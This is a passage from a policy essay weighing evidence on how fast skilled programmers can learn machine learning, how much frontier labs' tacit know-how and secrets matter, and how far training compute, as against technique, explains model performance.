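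The gains are hard to interpret because ARENA tests applicants' programming before admitting them but relies on surveys to measure what they learn. The summer cohort came from a larger pool of applicants and had more academic experience, yet it rated itself lower at the start in almost every subject. ARENA suggests that the doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. That is plausible, but if modesty can lower a rating by a point, growing confidence can raise it by as much without any change in skill. ARENA also asked participants afterwards whether their first ratings had been accurate, and in the winter cohort roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right.

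Answers to more specific questions are a little more informative. In the summer cohort, average confidence in building a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves full marks. Most of them had presumably just built one. But some participants said they and others had finished only about half of the interpretability material.

The estimate of nine or ten weeks for studying alone is a guess by people who had just been taught in a programme. They disagreed about how the teaching had helped. One thought its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, while another doubted they could have learned even a tenth of the material alone. If the first person is typical, someone with enough discipline could manage with the free materials, but if the second is typical, the estimate is far too low.

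Job outcomes are also inconclusive. Six summer participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end, but all six had secured them before the programme began. Six more were applying for particular jobs, and two of those applications had come about through the programme. Of the 29 winter participants, four were in hiring processes on the last day and 24 were applying elsewhere or planning to. ARENA would have to ask participants again a year later to find out how many got technical jobs. Its results so far support the claim that people with good programming skills and some background can become practitioners within one to three months and try out some of a research engineer's methods.

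### OpenAI's residency

OpenAI's residency tests premise 2 at a higher level, because managers decide at the end whether to hire each resident. The programme lasts six months and took its first cohort in April 2022. It replaced two earlier programmes, which OpenAI said had led to more than 20 full-time hires over three years, or one in six of its technical staff. Christine McLeavey, who went through both earlier programmes and later managed a research team, had already spent a year studying alone with online courses, including fast.ai, so her time at OpenAI was only part of her training.

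OpenAI's residency usually has 10 to 20 residents at a time, its manager, Jacqueline Hehir, said in an information session (OpenAI, 2025). A mentor works closely with each resident for the first 60 to 90 days. OpenAI doesn't require a degree, but residents must already know linear algebra, statistics and probability and be very strong programmers. Hehir said the technical bar is as high as for permanent staff, except that the interviews test these foundations instead of advanced machine learning.

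Hart Andrin, who spoke at the same session, had studied mathematics, taken one or two university courses in AI and worked for several years at hedge funds, using statistics to predict the stock market. Andrin said the technical side of the move to AI was fairly easy because both jobs involve large software systems that predict outputs from inputs. Andrin became a research scientist at OpenAI after the six-month residency, which built on years of closely related work.

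Not all OpenAI residents get job offers. In OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), Brydon Eastman, who has a doctorate in mathematical biology, estimated that his cohort had a "50% survival rate". He thought the outcome depended on how quickly people got things done. Some of those who didn't get offers, including several from academia, had tried to perfect an idea mathematically before they had any results. Hehir, without giving a number, described the share of residents whom OpenAI hires as very high, so Eastman's cohort may have been unusual. Someone whom OpenAI turns down may still be a good research engineer elsewhere.

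Residents who succeed seem to do so quickly. Eastman said colleagues usually treat residents as full-time employees by the third month. This is the best evidence that a person from another quantitative field can become a research engineer, and sometimes a frontier team member, in about six months. But these residents had passed a difficult interview and then worked every day with some of the field's leading researchers, on the company's own computers. The programme also has only 10 to 20 places, so it can't train large numbers of people.

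OpenAI has continued to look for candidates outside the field. For its 2026 residency, it invites applications from self-taught engineers and from researchers in other fields, such as physics and neuroscience. For a separate early-career group due to start in June 2026, it preferred candidates with high results in mathematics and programming competitions, research experience or independent AI projects. If winners of a mathematics Olympiad learn the job in a few months, that is weak evidence of how long an ordinary engineering graduate would need.

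### Anthropic's fellows and staff

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays fellows to do research for four months, guided by its staff. A September notice for the program from the engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or previous machine learning experience.

*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the programme's first cohort was meant for 10 to 15 people and lasted six months, and that over 80% of its members produced research papers. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows. Over 65% of them, or at least 130 people, had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. The publication rate may be lower than the first cohort's because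 the most recent fellows have had less time to publish.

The programme doesn't require experience, but many of the people it admits may have it, so these figures don't show that four months can turn a Python programmer into an AI researcher. Rumage reports that a relevant work history improves an applicant's chances, and Anthropic doesn't give separate results for fellows who arrived without any machine learning experience. Fellows also get a lot of help from Anthropic's researchers, who propose the projects and supervise them closely, and each fellow has about $15,000 a month for computing. Choosing a question that can be answered in four months is one of the harder parts of research, and the mentor does much of that for the fellow.

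Some of the published work also requires little or no network training. One group of fellows tested how 16 existing models behaved in simulated companies, and one of the programme's five tracks is about economics and policy. Anthropic ran a separate three-month fellowship for scientists in the summer of 2026. It looked for people with a doctorate or equivalent research experience, and machine learning experience was helpful but not necessary. The fellows tested and improved Claude's abilities in their own fields, which a chemist could do well without learning how to pretrain a model.

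Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that about half of the company's technical staff had no prior machine learning experience. This is strong evidence that people without training in the field can get into a frontier company. It is much weaker evidence about how long it takes to learn machine learning, because the page doesn't say how long these people took or whether all of them learned it. "Technical staff" may include people who work on security or on the systems that serve Claude to customers.

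About half of Anthropic's staff have doctorates and about half had no previous machine learning experience, but Anthropic's figures don't show how far these groups overlap. The figures are compatible with everyone in the second group having a doctorate in another field, such as physics, which would suggest that years of research training can substitute for machine learning experience. They are also compatible with no one in that group having a doctorate, which would suggest that good engineers need neither.

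### The longer estimates, in hours

In *How to Learn Machine Learning*, a guide published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Kian Katanforoosh estimates that a motivated person with a solid high-school education can become ready for a job in about two years. The guide recommends skills assessments sold by a company that Katanforoosh runs. The estimate is compatible with the shorter figures because it includes time to learn programming, and Brockman, Brown and Ziegler had all been programming for years. Katanforoosh advises people to start on machine learning early and pick up the mathematics as they need it.

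For research engineers, *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* suggests 700 to 1,400 hours, divided into levels of at least 100 to 200 hours each. Its author wasn't yet a research engineer and based the estimate mainly on other guides and conversations with people in the field. But the estimate is in hours, so it can be compared with the others. The next table assumes a full-time week of 40 hours and shows how long the same work would take someone with 10 hours a week.

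| Estimate | Full-time | At 10 hours a week | Level it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, minimum after the basics | 5 weeks | 5 months | Practitioner |
| Ziegler | 6 weeks | 5 to 6 months | Practitioner, and research engineer in one branch |
| ARENA 8.0, participants' guess for studying alone | 9.6 weeks | 9 months | Practitioner |
| *Levelling Up* | 4 to 8 months | 16 to 32 months | Research engineer |
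| Brown | 6 months | 2 years | Engineering job at an AI company |
| Brockman | 9 months | 3 years | Practitioner, then towards research engineer |

Premise 2 is therefore more accurate for people who can stop working. For someone with a job and a family, "months" can easily become years, even if they learn just as fast and stay interested. People who followed Stanford's CS336 at home reported much the same.

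The doctoral route takes even longer. In the Y Combinator interview, Altman said he often heard from people who wanted to work at OpenAI but thought they had to spend five or seven years on a doctorate first. He and Brockman were trying to talk engineers out of this belief. A doctorate takes that long partly because students have to find and answer an original question, which is a different skill from training networks with existing methods, so its length is a poor estimate of the time practitioners need. It may be a better estimate for the people who decide what a frontier company should try next. Rumage notes that companies have offered some top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that many of these people have doctorates and had studied neural networks for years. Companies would probably not pay that much for skills a good engineer could learn in six months.

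### What the successful cases leave out

People rarely publish essays about failing to learn machine learning. Suppose 100 people start studying, 30 pass a fair test of competence after six months, another 20 pass after twelve, and the other 50 give up. Anyone who interviews only the 50 who passed will find that it took them 8.4 months on average, but that figure leaves out the half who never became competent. Brockman's essay is valuable because it includes a failed attempt. If he had left OpenAI in the summer of 2018, his case would probably not be in the evidence.

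Selection into programmes has a similar effect. ARENA made either 30 or 35 offers for its summer cohort (its report gives both numbers), which is 5% or 6% of the applicants. People who do well in a coding test and an interview probably learn faster than average. But a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the rejected applicants couldn't have learned the material, because ARENA had room for only about 30 people. The number of applicants rose by half between the two cohorts, but the number of places didn't.

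A "quantitative background" can also mean either mathematics or programming, and nearly all of these routes start from strong programming. 80,000 Hours suggests the ability to pass a software engineering interview at Google as a benchmark. Hehir stressed coding more than anything else, and Eastman, despite knowing a lot of mathematics, went back to his undergraduate notes on software engineering. A theoretical physicist who has never worked on a large program could be further from competence than a web developer who has forgotten most of calculus. Premise 2 is well supported for experienced programmers who know some mathematics or are willing to learn it, but less so for mathematicians who can barely program.

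Whether learners had mentors matters most for conclusion B, which depends on people being able to learn without an expert. Ziegler and Brown came close to doing so, in six weeks and six months, although Ziegler had advice on what to study and Brown had a study group. The evidence for B is therefore fairly good for practitioners, but most of the evidence for research engineers, and nearly all of it for frontier team members, comes from people with expert supervisors. Closing laboratories could slow the supply of new experts at those two levels if supervision is essential, but would achieve much less if supervision only saves time. The cases don't show which is true, because hardly any of them involve people who reached those levels alone.

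### How to measure learning time

A better study would replace self-ratings with practical tests. Practitioners could get an unfamiliar dataset and a training script with several hidden faults, such as a learning rate that silently stops the network from learning. They would have two days to reach a given accuracy. Research engineers would have to reproduce the main result of a recent paper with a fixed amount of compute. Graders wouldn't know how anyone had studied, and the rules would have to specify which AI assistants participants could use.

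The researchers would recruit several hundred people, test their mathematics and programming, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would get free materials and rented computing, but only one would get a mentor. All participants, including those who stopped studying, would record their hours and take a competence test every three months. The main result would be the share of all participants who had passed after 200 hours, 400 hours and so on. The difference between the groups would show how much a mentor helps, and the initial scores would show whether mathematics or programming matters more.

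ARENA could run a cheaper version with the applicants it already has. It could admit the strongest as usual, fill the remaining places by lottery from the other qualified applicants, and give everyone in the lottery, admitted or not, the same practical test six months later. With so few places, it would need several cohorts to get a clear answer.

Frontier models are trained inside a handful of companies, so no outside test can show whether someone is ready to help train one. These companies could report how much machine learning their new employees knew when they arrived, and how long they took to run a large experiment without supervision. Hehir said that OpenAI has collected a lot of data from running its residency for several years. OpenAI could start by publishing how many residents it has taken and hired, broken down by background.

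## What frontier developers know that courses do not teach

OpenAI's residents are strong programmers who already know the mathematics, yet a mentor works closely with each of them for the first two or three months. Some of what they learn in that time is probably not in any paper or free course, and to that extent premise 1 is false.

Published methods, such as attention and GRPO, are available to anyone who can read the papers. Companies also keep secrets that could fit on one page, such as the exact proportions of web pages, code and mathematics in their training data. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing which odd movements in a loss curve deserve a day's investigation, passes between people who work together.

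A secret becomes public once someone who knows it or independently discovers it publishes it. Tacit knowledge spreads when people work together or change jobs. A ban on publishing would hardly affect it, but closing laboratories might.

### The TEA laser

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise one face among thousands, for example, but usually can't explain how.

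In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how scientists in physics laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until early 1970. The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

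In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved a person moving for a long period.

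In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one cause of failure. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench and run a long wire up to the top electrode. The long wire had too much inductance (it resisted sudden changes in current), so the laser didn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but line lengths on a circuit diagram have no meaning, so readers couldn't learn from it that the distance mattered.

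Even the experts didn't always know which details were important. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third filed them roughly by hand, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of what the articles left out was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything. Anyone can write down the length of a wire once they know it matters. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings and part numbers, though it began by phoning the authors. Collins also accepted that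 a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help.

This problem should be smaller for software. An engineer who downloads nanochat gets every detail, including those whose importance nobody has noticed, whereas the physicists had to rebuild the laser from what the diagram showed. But large training runs also depend on particular chips, networks and storage, which the download doesn't include.

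### What goes wrong in a large training run

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has published an unusually frank account of a large training run. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company's engineers trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, this takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 4,600 times as much as nanochat's run of January 2026. The SmolLM3 run used 384 GPUs for about a month.

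Hugging Face considers the choice of training data the biggest influence on how a model turns out, and intuition is a poor guide to choosing it. Scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse because the writing is so specialised, even though they seem like excellent training text. The engineers therefore tested mixtures on small models first. They trained SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, then on 2 trillion with better code and mathematics, and finally on 1.1 trillion that included worked reasoning. Partway through an earlier project, they had noticed that the model was weak at mathematics and code, and had built new datasets to fix this. Hugging Face has released the exact proportions for SmolLM3, so anyone can copy them, but knowing when to change them takes experience.

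The team had a rule never to change anything without testing it on a small scale, but small tests missed several faults. Soon after launch, training kept slowing down. Copying the data onto every machine solved part of the problem. The engineers then ran the program on single machines and saw the same slowdowns on each, which ruled out a faulty part in the cluster. When they cut the planned length from 3.2 million steps to 32,000, the slowdowns became smaller. The code that fed text to the network was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the test runs had been too short for this to matter.

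After the engineers replaced the data-loading code, the loss became noisier. They recognised the pattern from a bug they had seen a few years earlier. The new code read long documents from start to finish, so a single bad file could fill a training step. They shuffled the data and started again.

The most expensive fault didn't show up in the loss. After about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse on tests than the company's previous, smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, had done at the same stage. Nearly everything else had passed small tests, so the engineers suspected the code that split the network between two GPUs, which the smaller model hadn't needed. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the split, and the split version was worse. Both GPUs had been using the same random numbers to set their starting weights. The fix took a few lines of code,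 but the team had to restart the run. Engineers without records from an earlier model might have finished training without noticing the fault.

This kind of experience is expensive. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, the tests and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run. At the nanochat example's price of $3 an hour, that comes to over $480,000. Students can read about these faults for free, but practising on them takes far more compute than any course provides.

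OpenAI's engineers faced similar problems on a larger scale with GPT-4.5, which the company released in early 2025. *GPT-4.5* quotes at length from their public discussion of the run. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said they had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. They did very large trial runs beforehand and built tools to distinguish failing hardware from bugs in the code. When something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. One fault caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss, but the team kept looking for the cause. Rare faults can also corrupt results without causing a crash. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* mentions one, involving PyTorch's summation function, that took a lot of work to isolate.

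Much of this know-how eventually reaches teaching material or software. Stanford's CS336 doesn't teach students to keep thousands of chips working together, but *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture given at a US national laboratory in August 2026, covered part of the subject. It set aside about an hour for hardware failures, saving a run's progress and restarting it automatically. Weights & Biases reports that retraining GPT-4 would take far fewer people with OpenAI's improved systems. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

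So the know-how needed to reach a given standard seems to become easier to acquire, much as the cost of reaching it falls. But those two or three people would already have to be good at it. Hugging Face calls language-model training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3, writes in the summary of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

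### What it would take to protect this knowledge

The research organisation RAND has studied how companies could keep such knowledge from spreading. Its report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially better, for example more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers tacit knowledge as well as written secrets, but excludes chips, data, finished models and common knowledge such as backpropagation. An appendix gives examples from three stages of a model's life.

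| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Attention; scaling laws; ways to filter text; networks that use only some of their parameters for each token |
| Post-training | Reinforcement learning from human preferences; fine-tuning a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network |
| Running the model | Storing parameters with fewer digits; letting a small model draft text for a large one to check |

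These examples come from published papers, so they show how valuable such ideas have been, but not how valuable the companies' current secrets are. The study's main statistic is that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. It has the same limitation because it covers the whole field, including everything that companies published.

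Insights are harder to keep secret than a model's weights, a large file that a company can store on a few guarded servers. A training recipe may exist in code, in documents and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and many engineers need it to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable ideas, including attention, are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Anyone who has the weights can use the model immediately, but a recipe is useful only to those with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. They could use it to improve several generations of models.

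Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third resembles what security-conscious defence contractors already do. At the fourth, researchers would face strict rules on foreign travel and have to report relationships and submit publications to review. They could work remotely only from approved places and could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At the fifth, they could not work remotely on the protected insights at all and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, which would be particularly hard in AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several.

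The study doesn't estimate how much these measures would slow research. Its 20 experts mostly agreed that strict measures would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research, and most worked in security, so they may have underestimated the burden on researchers. If people learn tacit skills from one another, as the history of the TEA laser suggests, rules that keep colleagues apart will also slow the training of new frontier team members.

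### How large an advantage the secrets give

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought strict protection was worth the cost. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the secrets of American companies could soon give them the same advantage as 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that better methods make training about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, more efficient each year. If a company is *t* years ahead and keeps its methods secret, its advantage is then equivalent to

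10^(0.5*t*) times as much compute.

| Lead in methods | Equivalent advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

On this trend, Aschenbrenner's range requires a lead of two to four years. He did expect American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He also thought developers would run short of training text, and that those without the next breakthrough in methods would be stuck however much compute they had.

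Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that companies have much "secret sauce". In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), written with a co-author, he guesses that a frontier company's private information would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. In the table, a 2.5-month lead is worth only 1.3 times the compute. The comparison is rough, because he was asking what would help a well-connected safety researcher, not what someone would need to build a model. For example, he thinks it matters little that developers hide their data mixtures, whereas Hugging Face considers data more important than anything else.

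His main evidence is that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. This counts against Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that the gap would grow much wider within a couple of years. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), an interview published that August, quotes the podcaster Shawn Wang as saying that the gap was already widening. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that matched leading American ones on several tests and described its methods in technical reports.

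However, Aschenbrenner's prediction depended on the secrets not leaking, so he could say that open models have kept up because they did leak. Shlegeris himself also points out that developers of open-weight models have probably made substantial use of distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. This lets them copy some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them, so models with similar test scores may come from companies with very different levels of know-how. A fairer test would give each developer the same compute and no text from other companies' models. Outsiders can't run that test, though they can try to estimate each company's efficiency statistically.

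Some secrets have been important for a time. According to Shlegeris, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between model size and data, before Google DeepMind published them. He suspects that companies have fewer such secrets now. But if one company pulls clearly ahead, perhaps because AI is speeding up its research, he expects the gap to grow, because that company would have less reason to release its models quickly.

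### Pay and publication as evidence

Rumage reported that some companies have offered top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which also gives some idea of what this knowledge is worth. Such offers make sense if the secrets are as valuable as Aschenbrenner thinks. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Wang said that researchers who leave a company there can't violate its intellectual property rights, but they take what they have learned with them.

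Such offers could make sense even if nobody had any important secrets. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on compute, and one researcher's decisions make its training 3% more efficient. That is worth about $300 million, and the researcher could achieve it through good judgement, without knowing anything about a rival's methods. Secrets go out of date, often within months, while good judgement should last for years, so how quickly researchers' offers fall after they leave a frontier company could show whether companies are paying for secrets or judgement.

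The careers of people who left large developers for new companies suggest that skill matters a great deal. In Schneider and Hauser's interview, Alessio Fanelli, Wang's co-host, said that the French company Mistral's team included some of the people who wrote Meta's Llama paper, and that it had then built a better model for its size. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but Fanelli said that their Claude models had not yet reached the level of GPT-4. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, long after its founders lost access to OpenAI's secrets.

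The companies are offering these sums to people with years of experience. This is evidence for premise 3 only if "trained people" means experienced members of frontier teams, and premise 2 is not about those people.

The leading companies have also become more reluctant to publish. Researchers at Google described the transformer in 2017, and researchers at OpenAI published their scaling laws in 2020. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI did not disclose that model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, and *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* reports the same for the later GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In 2024, before these releases, Aschenbrenner slightly overstated the trend when he wrote that the leading companies no longer published their advances. Wang said that year that Google DeepMind still published many papers, and that Anthropic published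 a lot of research on interpretability but nothing on how it built Claude.

This reluctance is weak evidence that the secrets are decisive, because a company loses little by withholding a method. It might do so for an advantage of only two months, or keep quiet about its data for legal reasons. But the reluctance does make premise 1 less accurate at the frontier. People who rely on published work now depend more on developers such as DeepSeek and Hugging Face, which can publish only what they have worked out themselves.

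Outsiders sometimes work out quickly what a frontier developer has kept secret. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning method by November 2023, according to Shlegeris, and released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a method of its own in January 2025, four months after o1 and at least 14 months after OpenAI's early version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reconstruct. An American ban on publishing, or even government classification of the research, would probably not have kept the idea secret for longer, because OpenAI was already withholding its method and DeepSeek is in China.

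## How far computing power limits what trained people can build

Frontier teams' secrets and skills are of little use without chips. Premise 3 is that trained people, rather than compute, limit who can build advanced systems. Calculating how much compute training requires gives a rough first test of that claim.

### From a course model to Grok 4

Suppose a student trains a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 2.5 billion tokens. By the rule of six, this takes

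6 × 124 million × 2.5 billion ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

An H100 chip can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. If the student's program reaches half that speed, one chip finishes the job in about half an hour. At $3 an hour, that costs less than $2.

A university group or a small company could afford more computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At the same efficiency, these chips would perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

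| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The student's model | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 minutes |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 45 minutes |
| A run of 10²² FLOP | 10²² | 1 week |
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| A run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 years |

These times are optimistic. Nanochat's run got about half the assumed speed from each chip, and SmolLM3's about a fifth.

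xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest training run known to the research organisation Epoch AI as of July 2026. Renting enough H100 chips for that run would cost over $400 million at $3 an hour each. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so companies may have done larger runs since Grok 4 without disclosing them.

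This arithmetic shows that a frontier model needs an enormous amount of compute, but compute alone may not be enough. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some people suspected that xAI's methods were worse than other companies'. Separating the effects of compute and technique requires comparing many models.

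### Compute and technique in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute with the rule of six and collected its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted the equation

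ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model.

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term is the same for all models from the same nine- to twelve-month period, and captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected for their compute, including secret methods, good data, skilled engineers and the use of stronger models as teachers. The model term covers any variation that the other terms don't explain.

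Each term can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term for the most recent models is 0.69, and 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) is about 7.5. So matching a score from late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to break down two kinds of progress. The best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, and the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% got smaller.

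| Source of the change | Best model (log-odds) | Smallest model reaching 15% (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Technique matters much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared methods and developers' own advantages contributed about equally to that drop. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

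Developers also differ a lot in efficiency. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Efficiency varies almost as much within companies. At the major developers, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after allowing for who made them and when. Secrets shared across a whole company can't explain that spread. Some of it probably comes from experiments that worked better than others, and some from models built for other purposes, since a model specialised in programming will look inefficient on a general test.

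The 80–90% figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and the developer for about 14%. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

### What the 80–90% figure leaves open

The estimates are least precise for some of the companies with the most closely guarded methods. OpenAI's developer term is equivalent to having about 10 times the compute of a small developer, but the 95% range runs from about 0.2 times to about 550 times. That range is far too wide to settle whether Aschenbrenner or Shlegeris is more accurate about how valuable frontier companies' secrets are.

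The compute figures for closed models are also outsiders' estimates. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If their GPT-4.5 estimate is ten times too high and the coefficient stays the same, compute's contribution at the frontier falls from 2.9 to about 2.1. That is still three times the contribution of shared methods, so even an error this large would not change the main result.

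The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, whose developers get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning. Most of the results also depend on a single test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute still accounted for 73% of the best model's performance. However, shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute rather than 7.5, and the spread within companies was 186-fold rather than 41-fold.

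Companies with more compute also tend to have more talent and money, because a company that raises billions of dollars buys chips, hires experienced researchers and pays for better data at the same time. The developer term controls only for advantages that a company had throughout the period. If a company's staff improved as its training runs grew, the estimated effect of compute may include some of the effect of their work.

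Skilled people help make larger training runs possible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the budget in Stanford's scaling assignment, better data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They argue that the second figure understates the value of the designs, because many of them let engineers train on more chips, or for longer, without the run failing.

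Some techniques also become more valuable as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A student working on one GPU would have little reason to adopt it and no way to see its main benefit. In such cases compute and skill make each other more valuable, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the result comes from each.

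### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Technique may have become more important since the models in that study were built. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in November, although it would show competitors where the company stood. The loss is cross-entropy, which students also calculate in their own training runs, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not seen.

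GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across the three models, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that improvement is very recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years instead of about one.

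More compute could explain some of this, but under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. To speed up progress sevenfold, OpenAI would have needed far more compute, much better methods, or both. The published chart doesn't show how much compute each model used, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed. Raschka (2026) asked for those compute figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

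One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up with its own plans. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of research to a large stock of chips. This fits the record fairly well, since pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

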